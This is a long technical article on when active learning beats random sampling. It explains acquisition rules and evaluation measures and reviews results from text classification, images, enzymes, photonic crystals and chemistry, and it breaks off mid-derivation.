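# Why active learning beats random sampling on some tasks and loses on others

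## How active learning chooses examples and how it is compared with random sampling

Active learning is a machine-learning technique in which a partly trained model helps decide which examples people should label next. Supervised models learn from inputs paired with correct answers, called labels, and they often need hundreds or thousands of these pairs. The inputs tend to be easy to collect, but labeling them can be slow. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate from speech recognition that marking the individual sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for a minute of speech.

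Random sampling picks the examples to label uniformly at random. Active learning tries to do better by choosing the examples whose labels would improve the model most. In published comparisons, active learning has sometimes reached a given score with well under half the labels that random sampling needed, and sometimes needed more than twice as many.

### The loop

The usual version starts from a pool, a large collection of unlabelled examples, and runs like this:

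1. Annotators label a small seed set, usually drawn at random from the pool.
2. The researchers train a model on the seed set.
3. They run the model over the rest of the pool, and an acquisition function, the rule that does the choosing, turns its output into scores.
4. Annotators label a batch of high-scoring examples.
5. The researchers retrain the model on everything labelled so far and go back to step 3, until the budget of labels runs out.

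Older active learning methods often selected one example per round. Sener and Savarese (2017) explained in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that this fails for deep networks because one extra example has no measurable effect on accuracy and every round requires a full training run. Batches of tens or hundreds of examples are now normal.

Researchers usually simulate annotation rather than use live annotators. They take a labeled dataset, hide its labels, and reveal each one only when the acquisition function picks that example. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, did this with collections of reviews, questions and other short texts. They set aside a random 20% of each collection for testing, treated the rest as the pool, and used 2.5% of the pool as the seed set. They compared each model trained on actively chosen examples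 with the same model trained on an equal number of random examples, and averaged the results over ten runs, each with a different seed set.

A simulation of this kind counts every label as equal effort, which makes active learning look somewhat better than it is. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) points out that in wildlife monitoring, an expert confirms a clear animal call in seconds but may need a long analysis for an ambiguous one, and acquisition functions often pick the ambiguous ones.

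### Choosing by uncertainty

The simplest acquisition functions need only the model's class probabilities. Write $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for the probabilities of one pool example, sorted from highest to lowest. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples about which the current model is least sure, and it has three main versions:

- Least confidence picks the example with the largest $1 - p_1$.
- Margin sampling picks the example with the smallest $p_1 - p_2$.
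- Maximum-entropy sampling picks the example with the largest entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and greatest when the classes share it evenly.

Least-confidence, margin and maximum-entropy sampling can choose different examples. Suppose a model predicts the probabilities A = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and B = (0.44, 0.28, 0.28) for two pool examples with three possible classes. Margin sampling picks A because its top two probabilities differ by only 0.01, compared with 0.16 for B. Maximum-entropy sampling picks B because its entropy is 1.07 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), compared with 0.74 for A and a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Least-confidence sampling also picks B, because one minus the highest probability is 0.56 for B and 0.50 for A. The model gives A's third class almost no probability and splits the rest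 nearly evenly between the other two, while for B it weakly favours one class and gives substantial probability to all three.

With two classes, the three rules agree. The second probability is $1 - p_1$, so the least-confidence score is $1 - p_1$, the margin is $2p_1 - 1$, and the entropy is $-p_1 \log p_1 - (1-p_1)\log(1-p_1)$. As $p_1$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the least-confidence score and the entropy fall steadily, while the margin rises steadily. Each rule therefore ranks examples by how close $p_1$ is to 0.5, closest first. Comparing the rules on a two-class task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, cannot show a difference between them.

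When there are more than two classes, Settles suggests using entropy if the model should give good probabilities and margin if it should make few classification errors. He also reports that empirical comparisons of the three rules had given mixed results.

Least confidence needs an adjustment for tasks that label whole sequences. A long sentence has many tags to get right, so its best tag sequence has a low probability even when the model handles every word well, and least confidence would keep choosing long sentences. For finding names in text, Lowell and colleagues used a version that divides the log-probability of the predicted sequence by the number of words.

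### Choosing by disagreement

A model can be uncertain about an example because the example is ambiguous or because the model was trained on too little data. A single model's probabilities don't separate these causes, and more labels help only with the second. Query by committee tries to isolate the second cause by training several models on the labels collected so far and picking the examples on which their predictions differ. Lowell and colleagues used ten models, each trained on a fresh resample of the labelled data.

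There are two common measures of disagreement. Vote entropy counts the votes $V_i$ for each class among the $C$ models and takes the entropy of the shares:

$$-\sum_i \frac{V_i}{C} \log \frac{V_i}{C}$$

The other uses the full probabilities. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between each model's prediction $P_c$ and the committee's mean prediction $\bar{P}$:

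$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_i P_c(y_i \mid x) \log \frac{P_c(y_i \mid x)}{\bar{P}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Training ten large networks per round is expensive. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, got a committee out of one network by using dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. They left dropout on at prediction time, so that each of $T$ passes over the same image came from a slightly different network. Their score, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions:

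$$H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{p}^{\,t}\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(\hat{p}^{\,t})$$

The score is high only when the first term is large and the second is small. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that this happens only when the data so far leave several explanations open and the draws from the model contradict one another. If every pass gives an image in a two-class problem the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), both terms equal 0.69 nats and BALD is zero. If half the passes give a second image (0.99, 0.01) and the other half give it (0.01, 0.99), the average prediction is still (0.5, 0.5), but each pass is nearly certain, so BALD is 0.64 nats. Maximum-entropy sampling gives both images the same score because it uses only the average prediction.

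BALD and the Kullback–Leibler score are algebraically the same, but their committees come from different sources. The name BALD also covers more than one formula. Lowell and colleagues used a simpler variant, the fraction of passes that disagree with the most popular class, so two results for BALD may concern different rules.

### Choosing by coverage

Core-set selection ignores the model's uncertainty altogether. It treats each example as a point in space, normally the space of features that a network computes from its input, and picks a batch that leaves no pool example far from a labelled one. With $s^0$ for the examples already labelled, $s^1$ for the new batch of at most $b$, and $\Delta$ for distance, Sener and Savarese solve

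$$\min_{s^1 : |s^1| \le b} \; \max_i \; \min_{j \in s^0 \cup s^1} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

Finding an exact solution takes too much computation, so a greedy procedure approximates it by adding, one at a time, the example farthest from all those already chosen.

The justification is a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any example to its nearest labelled neighbour. If losses and class probabilities change smoothly with the input, and the model fits its labelled examples perfectly, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the average loss over all $n$ examples is at most

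$$\delta(\lambda^l + \lambda^\mu L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ the number of classes, and the two $\lambda$ terms measure the smoothness. The bound does not include the number of labels, so a new label improves the guarantee only if it shrinks $\delta$. This is a worst-case bound and its first term grows with the number of classes, so it is weak for a task with hundreds of them. Sener and Savarese also concede that perfect fit is not entirely realistic.

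BADGE, which Ash and colleagues published in 2020, combines uncertainty with coverage. It builds on an older idea that Settles describes, expected gradient length: choose the example whose label would change the model most. The change depends on the unknown label, so BADGE fills in the model's own top prediction $\hat{y}$ and computes the gradient that training on that guess would produce in the last layer. With $h(x)$ for the features entering that layer, the part of the gradient belonging to class $i$ is

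$$g_i(x) = \big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = \hat{y}]\big)\, h(x)$$

A confident prediction gives a gradient near zero, and an uncertain one gives a long gradient. BADGE then draws a batch of examples whose gradients lie far apart, which favours long gradients that point in different directions. If A and B from the earlier example had the same features, their gradients would be 0.70 and 0.69 times as long as $h(x)$. Based on length alone, BADGE would be almost equally likely to pick either one, although margin and entropy rank them in opposite orders.

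### Measuring success

The basic result of an active learning experiment is a learning curve, which plots the model's score on test data against the number of labels. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed 449 papers on active learning from 2017 to 2024, nearly all from six large AI conferences. Of these, 306 tested an acquisition method, and 280 of those introduced a new one. Of the 306 papers, 271 showed learning curves, which readers mostly had to judge by eye. Only 26 compared the number of labels needed to reach a set score, while 169 compared scores at the final budget. Random sampling, the most obvious baseline, was included in 241 papers and missing from the other 65.

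One way to compare two learning curves is to measure the gap between their scores at a fixed labeling budget. Relative gain is that gap as a percentage of the random-sampling score. In an example from Settles, a classifier that separates baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy after 30 actively chosen labels and 73% after 30 random ones, a relative gain of 11%. The same result cuts errors from 27% to 19%, a reduction of about 30%, so the advantage looks larger when a paper reports the reduction in errors.

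The area under the curve takes in every budget at once. *Greedy Volume Maximization of Gradient Embeddings for Long-Tailed Frame-Level Bioacoustic Active Learning* (2026) gives the usual normalised form, where $m_k$ is the score at budget $b_k$ and $K$ is the last round:

$$\frac{1}{b_K - b_0} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (b_k - b_{k-1}) \frac{m_k + m_{k-1}}{2}$$

This is the average score over the budgets tested, so it can hide that one method leads at some budgets and trails at others. In *BoSS*, Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026) computed it separately for the early, middle and late parts of each curve. They trained a classifier on the fixed features of a pretrained image model and added labels in 20 rounds, with 50 labels per round for DTD (47 kinds of texture) and 200 per round for Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object).

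| Dataset | Part of the curve | Random sampling | Core-set | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | early | 0.531 | 0.519 | −2.3% |
| DTD | middle | 0.695 | 0.701 | +0.9% |
| DTD | late | 0.734 | 0.746 | +1.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | early | 0.496 | 0.508 | +2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | middle | 0.681 | 0.669 | −1.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | late | 0.720 | 0.710 | −1.4% |

Core-set selection starts behind random sampling and finishes ahead on DTD, and does the reverse on Tiny ImageNet. When the three parts are averaged, the difference on either dataset is about 0.003 or less, which looks like no effect. The gaps in the individual parts are also small, and the table in *BoSS* has no error bars, although each figure is a mean of ten runs. A later section covers how much results vary between random seeds.

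The other way to compare learning curves is to fix a score and compare how many labels each method needs to reach it. Data efficiency is the number random sampling needs divided by the number active learning needs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues reached 5% error with 835 random images or 335 chosen by the active learning method BALD, a data efficiency of 2.5. At 10% error the counts were 255 and 145, a data efficiency of 1.8. The choice of target can therefore change how effective active learning appears in the same experiment. A saving measured against the whole pool is even harder to interpret. McEwen and colleagues note that an archive of millions of camera-trap photographs contains so many near-duplicates that a small random sample might do almost as well as the full set.

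The speed-up factor, which Kath and colleagues introduced formally in their 2026 paper, removes the choice of target. It is the number of labels a method needs divided by the number random sampling needs, so it runs opposite to data efficiency: 0.8 means a fifth fewer labels, and anything above 1 means that random sampling won. To get one number for a whole curve, they fit a standard shape such as

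$$\hat{p}(x) = a_\infty\big(1 - e^{\,a_0 - x/b}\big)$$

where $x$ counts the labels added to the seed set. All methods share the starting score and the ceiling $a_\infty$, the score with the whole pool labelled. Only the stretch $b$ differs, and the speed-up factor is $b$ for the method divided by $b$ for random sampling. In their tests it moved less than the area under the curve when they changed the point at which labelling stopped.

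The fit is not always reliable. The paper tested two curve shapes, the one above and an S-shaped one, on four datasets with up to 1,400 labels. For BALD, the two shapes gave 0.65 and 0.72 on a small set of landscape data, a clear win, and 2.42 and 2.13 on German speech, a clear loss. On the photographs of MS COCO they gave 2.62 and 1.78, which both indicate a loss but differ widely on its size. The paper advises against using the measure when a curve is far from steadily rising, or when the model is less than 20–30% of the way to its ceiling.

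A bigger problem is the assumption that the ratio of labels stays about the same at every score. Kath and colleagues support it with a synthetic example and their own curves, and they mention the MNIST counts of Gal and colleagues as a rare published table that could be used to infer the ratio. But those counts give a ratio for BALD of 0.57 at 10% error and 0.40 at 5%, so it varies noticeably. The assumption also rules out crossings, because two curves that differ only in $b$ never meet between the start and the ceiling. Core-set selection on DTD is behind random sampling early and ahead later, but it would get a single factor, probably close to 1.

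## How often active learning wins, and which rule wins where

In 2018 Lowell and colleagues tested how reliably active learning beats random sampling on two language tasks where earlier papers had reported good results. One task was text classification, for which they used four small English collections:

- Movie Reviews: 10,662 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative
- Subjectivity: 10,000 statements, objective or subjective
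- TREC: 5,952 questions, sorted into six subjects such as people or places
- Customer Reviews: 3,775 product reviews, positive or negative

They trained three kinds of classifier on each collection. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model that uses word frequencies. The convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short runs of words, and the LSTM is a network that processes the text word by word, here in both directions.

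The other task was named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and tagging each as a person, place, organisation or other type. For this task they used about 300,000 words of Reuters news (CoNLL-2003) and about two million words of news, conversation and web text (OntoNotes 5.0). They trained both a conditional random field (CRF), which is an older linear model, and a neural network that combines an LSTM with a CNN.

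The acquisition functions were uncertainty sampling (by entropy for classification), query by committee and the simplified version of BALD. The experiments omitted BALD for the SVM and the CRF because it needs dropout, and omitted query by committee on OntoNotes because a committee was too slow to train. The published tables give scores with 10% and 20% of the pool labelled.

### The best rule and a rule fixed in advance

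The experiments covered 24 combinations of three classifiers, four collections and two budgets. At least one acquisition function beat random sampling in 18 of them (75%). But someone labelling data in practice can't try every acquisition function and keep the best one. When each function was compared with random sampling separately, active learning won 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%).

The accuracies that Lowell and colleagues published show where the 39 wins came from:

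| Collection | SVM | CNN | LSTM | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 1 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 16 |
| Subjectivity | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 16 |
| TREC | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 16 |
| Customer Reviews | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 10 of 16 |

On Subjectivity, every active learning rule beat random sampling, with every model and at both budgets. On the other three datasets combined, active learning won 23 times, lost 23 times and tied twice, so its overall majority comes from Subjectivity alone.

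Whether active learning helps can also depend on the model, even on the same dataset. On Customer Reviews, the CNN gained from all three rules at both budgets and the LSTM gained from none of them, although both started from the same seed sets and chose from the same pool.

The widest swings came from the CNN on TREC:

| Share of pool labelled | Random sampling | Entropy | Committee | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
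| 10% | 70.9 | 69.0 | 62.8 | 71.0 |
| 20% | 76.1 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

In the text-classification results, the largest loss to random sampling is the committee's 8.1 points at the 10% budget, and the largest gain is BALD's 3.7 points at 20%. Entropy sampling does worse than random sampling at 10% but better at 20%. BALD is level with random sampling at 10%, so a team that checked its results then would have seen no sign of the later gain.

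Many of the other differences are too small to mean much. On Movie Reviews with 20% of the pool labelled, the LSTM scored 67.2 with random sampling, 67.1 with BALD, 67.0 with entropy and 66.8 with the committee. All three rules lost to random sampling, but the worst lost by about nine sentences in a test set of roughly 2,100. Of the 64 comparisons, 16 are ties or gaps of 0.2 points or less, and the tables have no error bars. Without those 16, active learning won 30 times and lost 18.

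Active learning did much better on entity recognition, winning all 16 comparisons in the tables where the same model chose the examples and then learned from them. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 points of F1, a score that combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of true names found. The CRF gained more than the neural network. For example, with 10% of OntoNotes labelled, the CRF scored 75.5 with uncertainty sampling and 73.8 with random sampling, while the neural network scored 83.1 and 82.6. Lowell and colleagues also trained second models on the chosen examples, and the results for text classification were much worse.

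Their choice of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a neural network, turned out to matter as much as the choice of rule. Their experiments closely resembled those in a 2018 paper by Aditya Siddhant and Zachary Lipton, but their early results were very different. They traced much of the gap to the word vectors. They had started with a set called word2vec, while the earlier experiments had used one called GloVe. They switched to GloVe for the published results.

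### Text classification with pretrained representations

Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, ran a larger comparison with newer tools. They used five standard datasets, including news stories, film reviews and sentences from medical abstracts, and cut each to a pool of 20,000 texts. Each run stopped at 5,000 labels.

They also varied the prediction pipeline, their term for a text representation combined with a classifier. Six of their seven pipelines used a pretrained model to turn each text into a fixed list of numbers, then trained a linear SVM or a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on those numbers. The three representations were averaged word vectors and two sentence encoders, USE and MPNet. The seventh pipeline retrained all the weights of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, on the labelled texts in every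 round.

Besides margin sampling, they tested three more recent rules:

- CAL picks texts whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of their nearest neighbours.
- DAL trains an extra classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then picks the texts that look most unlabelled.
- REAL groups the pool into clusters and picks texts whose predicted class differs from the majority prediction in their cluster.

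Random sampling as a fifth rule and two batch sizes, 200 and 500, bring the total to 350 configurations. Ghose and Nguyen ran each one three times. In every round they tuned the classifier's settings on held-out labels and, except for RoBERTa, adjusted its probabilities to match how often it was right. They say many active learning studies skip one or both of these steps, which matters because most acquisition functions depend on the probabilities.

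They computed the relative gain in F1 at many points along each learning curve. It was negative 51.82% of the time. Where it was zero or positive, it averaged 0.89%, and over everything it averaged −0.74%. The average size of a loss, $L$, follows from those three figures:

$$0.4818 \times 0.89 + 0.5182 \times L = -0.74, \qquad L \approx -2.3$$

A typical loss was therefore about two and a half times as large as a typical gain. With gains and losses of those sizes, a rule has to match or beat random sampling about 72% of the time just to break even. None of the four did:

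| Rule | Share of comparisons lost | Average gain otherwise | Average loss | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 38.45% | 0.97% | −2.2% | −0.25% |
| REAL | 43.10% | 0.89% | −2.0% | −0.34% |
| CAL | 55.60% | 0.81% | −2.6% | −1.07% |
| DAL | 70.12% | 0.82% | −2.2% | −1.29% |

The average losses in the table come from doing the same calculation for each rule. The sizes of wins and of losses were similar across rules, so the rules differed mostly in how often they lost. Margin sampling, which dates from 2001, did best. DAL, which selects texts unlike those already labelled without using the classifier's predictions, did worst.

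The pipelines differed even more. With RoBERTa, active learning lost only 7.71% of the comparisons and gained 1.01% on average. With each of the other six pipelines, it lost between 47% and 64% of them, and its average gain across the six was −1.03%. The overall figure of 51.82% combines one pipeline where active learning nearly always helped slightly with six where it usually hurt or made no difference. If Ghose and Nguyen had included three models like RoBERTa and four of the others, active learning would have won most of the time. They weighted all configurations equally, assuming that a practitioner is as likely to meet one as another. That is fair when we don't know which are more common, but it makes the overall percentage depend on which pipelines they picked.

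To compare how much the rule and the pipeline matter, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the relative gain from both. The importance score was 0.63 for the pipeline and 0.42 for the rule. They suspect that RoBERTa did well because one network both represents the text and classifies it, which may make its representation of the data more coherent. They add that its pretraining could be the cause instead, and the study can't separate the two explanations because it included only one such model.

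Some of Ghose and Nguyen's smaller findings are hard to explain simply. USE gave better relative gains than MPNet, although MPNet ranked about 100 places higher on a standard ranking of text representations. They guess that USE's blurrier representation helps a rule cover the range of subjects sooner. Batch size made no significant difference overall (p = 0.90), but RoBERTa clearly gained more with batches of 200 than with batches of 500.

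The comparisons along one learning curve share most of their labels, so a run that starts badly can add several losses to the count. Each configuration also had only three runs. The percentages are therefore not precise to two decimal places, but these problems are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between RoBERTa and the rest.

### Leaving active learning switched on

Some labelling tools can run active learning permanently in the background. If active learning never did worse than random sampling, this would be sensible even with unreliable gains, because it would use only extra computing time. Ghose and Nguyen examined this "always on" use and found that losses to random sampling rule it out for most of their pipelines.

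Most of the losses also came early in the learning curve, when labels are scarce and a team would most want help. As the labelled set grew, more combinations of rule and pipeline matched or beat random sampling. But the difference from random sampling shrank for all of them, even the winners, so the late improvement mostly reflects the two methods giving similar results. A team can expect a small gain if it continues to 4,000 or 5,000 labels, but it risks a loss if it stops early. Ghose and Nguyen found no way to predict when a given project would go from a loss to a gain.

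The older text-classification results only partly follow this pattern. In Lowell and colleagues' tables, active learning won 18 of 32 comparisons with 10% of the pool labelled and 21 of 32 with 20%. The increase came from TREC, where wins rose from one to six out of eight. On Movie Reviews, they fell from four to two.

### Tables, photographs and enzymes

Results published in 2026 are no more uniform. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced a software package for measuring a model's uncertainty and used it to compare many such measures as acquisition functions. They trained a small neural network on two datasets of numbers in tables. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All runs started with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen examples and added 1,000 labels per round, up to 11,000 for the tables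 and 10,000 for the photographs.

Many methods for measuring uncertainty also change the model, for instance by training several networks and averaging their predictions. Such an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, whatever examples it learns from. Hofman and colleagues therefore separated the effect of the model from the effect of how examples are chosen by running each modified model with its own uncertainty measure, with margin and least-confidence sampling, and with random sampling.

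On the tabular datasets, no method beat the plain network with margin sampling, and most failed to beat the plain network with random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles clearly beat the plain network with margin sampling. But ensembles trained on random examples already matched that network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from being better predictors. Anyone who compared an actively trained ensemble with a single network trained on random examples would have credited the whole improvement to active learning.

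The comparison also tested the reasoning behind BALD and query by committee. Both select examples by the uncertainty that comes from too little data (epistemic uncertainty) and leave out the uncertainty that comes from ambiguous examples (aleatoric uncertainty). On tabular datasets, however, Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty. The best methods there only rescale a single model's probabilities, so they can't capture epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic, but the gap was smaller.

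They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful even when the examples are ambiguous. They also allow that the principle may be sound but the estimates too poor to rank examples well. Two tabular datasets and one image dataset are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The runs also began with 1,000 labels, so they don't show what happens when a project has only a few dozen.

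In one biology study, random sampling tied with or beat the best rules. Babjac and Hoarfrost (2026), in *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction*, trained models to predict an enzyme's function from its amino acid sequence. They used CLEAN, a published system that places enzymes with similar functions close together, and a plain two-layer network. They measured F1 on several test sets, including Test-1, which resembles the training data, and new-392, which includes some functions missing from the training data.

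| Rule | CLEAN, Test-1 | CLEAN, new-392 | Two-layer, Test-1 | Two-layer, new-392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.843 | 0.575 | 0.756 | 0.486 |
| Least confidence | 0.842 | 0.568 | 0.767 | 0.525 |
| Margin | 0.841 | 0.556 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Entropy | 0.841 | 0.560 | 0.725 | 0.518 |
| Committee | 0.840 | 0.559 | 0.694 | 0.387 |
| BALD | 0.812 | 0.529 | 0.759 | 0.501 |

With CLEAN, random sampling came first on both of these test sets, though its lead on Test-1 is far too small to be meaningful. With the two-layer network, least confidence and margin beat random sampling on these two test sets and on two others. The committee lost to random sampling on all four with that network, but it was unusual. Babjac and Hoarfrost used three uncertainty rules to score one model's predictions, rather than training several models, and picked the enzymes on which the rules disagreed most.

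The experiment is a weak test of label savings, however. The active learning runs added 6,000 enzymes per step and had used the entire training set of about 185,000 by the 31st step. The CLEAN runs reached their best validation loss much later, on average between epochs 59 and 81, depending on the rule. By then the models had usually trained on the same enzymes and differed mainly in the order the enzymes were added.

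Babjac and Hoarfrost emphasize a different saving, in computation. Their best active learner, entropy sampling, processed 48% fewer examples before stopping than ordinary training, which uses all the data from the start. But the random sampling runs also started with a small training set and enlarged it, and they stopped at epoch 67 on average, earlier than every rule except entropy. By the same calculation, they processed roughly 38% fewer examples than ordinary training, compared with 23% for least confidence. Most of entropy sampling's saving therefore seems to come from enlarging the training set gradually, which needs no acquisition function.

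### Clear wins in physics and chemistry

Active learning has done much better in some problems where a simulation supplies the labels. A photonic crystal is a material whose repeating structure blocks light in a range of frequencies called its band gap. Simulating the gap is slow, so physicists train neural networks to predict it from the structure. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (Lopez, Loh and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 11,376 two-dimensional designs, each drawn as a 32-by-32 pixel grid.

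This is regression, meaning that the network predicts a number instead of a class, so entropy and margin don't apply as they stand. Lopez and colleagues gave each weight in the network's last layer a range of plausible values instead of a single value. If $x$ is the list of features that reaches the last layer, $\Sigma_w$ holds the variances of the weights and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the constant term, then the uncertainty of the prediction is

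$$s(x) = x^{\top} \Sigma_w\, x + \sigma_b^2$$

The score is large when a design relies on features whose weights are still uncertain. Calculating it takes one pass through one network, so it needs much less compute than a committee.

Active learning started from 50 random designs and added the 50 with the highest scores in each round, until it had 2,500. Random sampling used the same network and schedule, and the experiment was run ten times. Active learning had the lower error at every budget. It needed 935 labels on average (95% confidence interval 870 to 1,000) to match the error of random sampling with 2,500, a data efficiency of 2.70. An ensemble of ten networks did about equally well but took roughly ten times the computation.

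Lopez and colleagues also checked the score by sorting the test designs by predicted uncertainty and comparing that order with the network's actual errors. Higher uncertainty went with larger error after the first 50 labels and throughout the rest of the run. Few active learning studies include this check, and it makes the result easier to believe. The saving still applies only to one dataset and one target error, and a different target could give a different number, as it did in Gal and colleagues' work on handwritten digits.

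Results in chemistry are similar but less certain. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) studies machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. On a benchmark of chemical reactions, these models learned fastest with selection rules based on the internal features of a pretrained model. Rules based on conventional chemical descriptions did less well, though at least one still beat random sampling. Each method was run only twice, and each round added only five structures. The main comparison shows each method with the selection rule that worked best for it, so it overstates the results someone choosing a rule in advance could expect. In the text-classification study by Lowell and colleagues, the same kind of hindsight made a difference of 14 percentage points.

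*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) reports that a modified form of entropy sampling beat random sampling on average across 24 settings in 3D medical imaging.

Active learning can lose to random sampling even on scientific data, depending on the goal. Hayman (2026), in *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery*, looked back at the search for molecules in TMC-1, a cloud of interstellar gas. The aim was to find, in a pool of 1,434 candidates, the molecules that astronomers later detected. Ranking the candidates by the model's uncertainty gave an AUC of 0.210, far worse than the 0.5 expected from a random order. The AUC is the chance that a molecule detected later ranks above one that nobody has detected.

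The detected molecules were mostly close relatives of ones already known, and the model was confident about them. A search that picked likely detections and updated its model after every observation found half of the 63 detectable molecules in a median of 200 observations, against 717.5 expected from a random order. Uncertainty sampling, the standard rule, is meant to improve a model, but the goal here was to find positives. Hayman's result is a reason for caution when using the rule for other purposes, but it gives little evidence about whether the rule trains good models.

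### Which rules do well, and where the evidence runs out

Simple uncertainty rules have the best record across these comparisons. In the classification experiments of Lowell and colleagues, entropy sampling won 17 of 24 comparisons, BALD 10 of 16 and the committee 12 of 24. Margin sampling lost least often in Ghose and Nguyen's study and was the strongest rule in the study by Hofman and colleagues, who note that earlier benchmarks also ranked it near the top. It takes very little computation and has no settings to tune, so it is a reasonable choice for someone with no other information.

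This doesn't make margin or entropy a safe choice. On TREC with 10% of the pool labelled, entropy sampling lost to random sampling with all three classifiers. BALD has a poorer record overall, but with the CNN it won seven of its eight comparisons, as many as entropy did. The photonic-crystal rule measures only epistemic uncertainty, the kind that did worse on the tables of Hofman and colleagues, yet it produced one of the largest savings of 2026. A ranking of rules from one kind of problem may not hold for another.

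Reported gains also tend to be largest in papers that introduce the winning method. Lowell and colleagues and Ghose and Nguyen, who had no acquisition function of their own to promote, found results close to even. This difference is partly to be expected, since people develop methods for problems where they see room for improvement. Lopez and colleagues also ran a careful comparison with matched seeds. But most papers that test an acquisition function also introduce one, and a method that lost to random sampling is less likely to be published, so the literature probably makes active learning look more dependable than it is.

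Combining results from different papers doesn't solve the problem, because their baselines differ. McEwen and colleagues cite a survey which found that scores for random sampling vary by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. That is more than ten times the average gain that Ghose and Nguyen measured in the cases where active learning didn't lose. A new rule can appear to beat random sampling only because its inventors compared it with a weaker baseline from another study. Only comparisons within one study, with the same training procedure for active learning and random sampling, are worth counting.

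Even those comparisons seldom isolate a cause. Subjectivity and Movie Reviews are both balanced two-class collections of about 10,000 English sentences, and Lowell and colleagues used the same models and budgets on both. Active learning still won every time on one and lost more often than it won on the other, so neither the number of classes nor the size of the pool can explain the difference. The photonic crystal task differs from both in almost every respect. The network predicts a number, the designs come from a formula that covers the space fairly evenly, and the labels come from a simulation that gives the same answer every time, whereas two people may disagree about whether a film review is favourable.

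## Label noise and the lowest error a model can reach

When people can disagree about the right label, no model can predict every label correctly, however many examples it learns from. A model can also be too simple for its task, as when a linear classifier can't follow a curved boundary between two classes. Both problems contribute to the limiting error, which is the error a model approaches as the number of labels grows.

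Uncertainty sampling tends to save the most labels when the lowest error a model can reach is small. If a model can reach 99% accuracy, it soon classifies most of the pool correctly and with confidence, and random sampling keeps labeling those easy examples. If it can reach only 75%, it stays unsure about much of the pool, so a random example is often nearly as useful as one picked for its uncertainty.

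In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) worked out how much labeling uncertainty sampling should save for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They wanted to explain why uncertainty sampling had lost to random sampling in some earlier papers and had needed only a fifth as many labels in another.

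### From the limiting error to the number of labels saved

With two classes, logistic regression multiplies an example's features $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds the results to get a score, $x \cdot w$. The probability of the positive class is

$$\sigma(x \cdot w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x \cdot w}}$$

The decision boundary consists of the points where the score is zero and the probability is 0.5. The weights the model approaches with unlimited labels are $w^*$, and its limiting error is $\text{Err}$.

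Ordinary uncertainty sampling keeps retraining the model as labels arrive, which makes it hard to analyse. Mussmann and Liang simplified it to two stages. In the first, they train a model on a random seed set. In the second, they use that model to pick all the remaining examples to label, mostly those nearest its decision boundary plus a small share at random. They then train a final model on the examples picked in the second stage.

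The derivation compares how precisely each method's labels determine the weights. Fisher information measures this, and for logistic regression the average information per label is

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(1-\sigma)\,xx^{\top}\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the example's probability under $w^*$. The matrix $xx^{\top}$ shows which weights the example helps to estimate, and $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ sets how much it helps. That factor is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Other things being equal, a label at the boundary is worth about 25 times as much as a label for an example that the model would classify with 99% confidence.

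Under random sampling, the average covers the whole pool. The probability depends only on which side of the boundary an example lies and how far away it is. If that position is independent of the example's position in every other direction, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(1-\sigma)]\;\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$$

Uncertainty sampling picks examples at the boundary, where $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so

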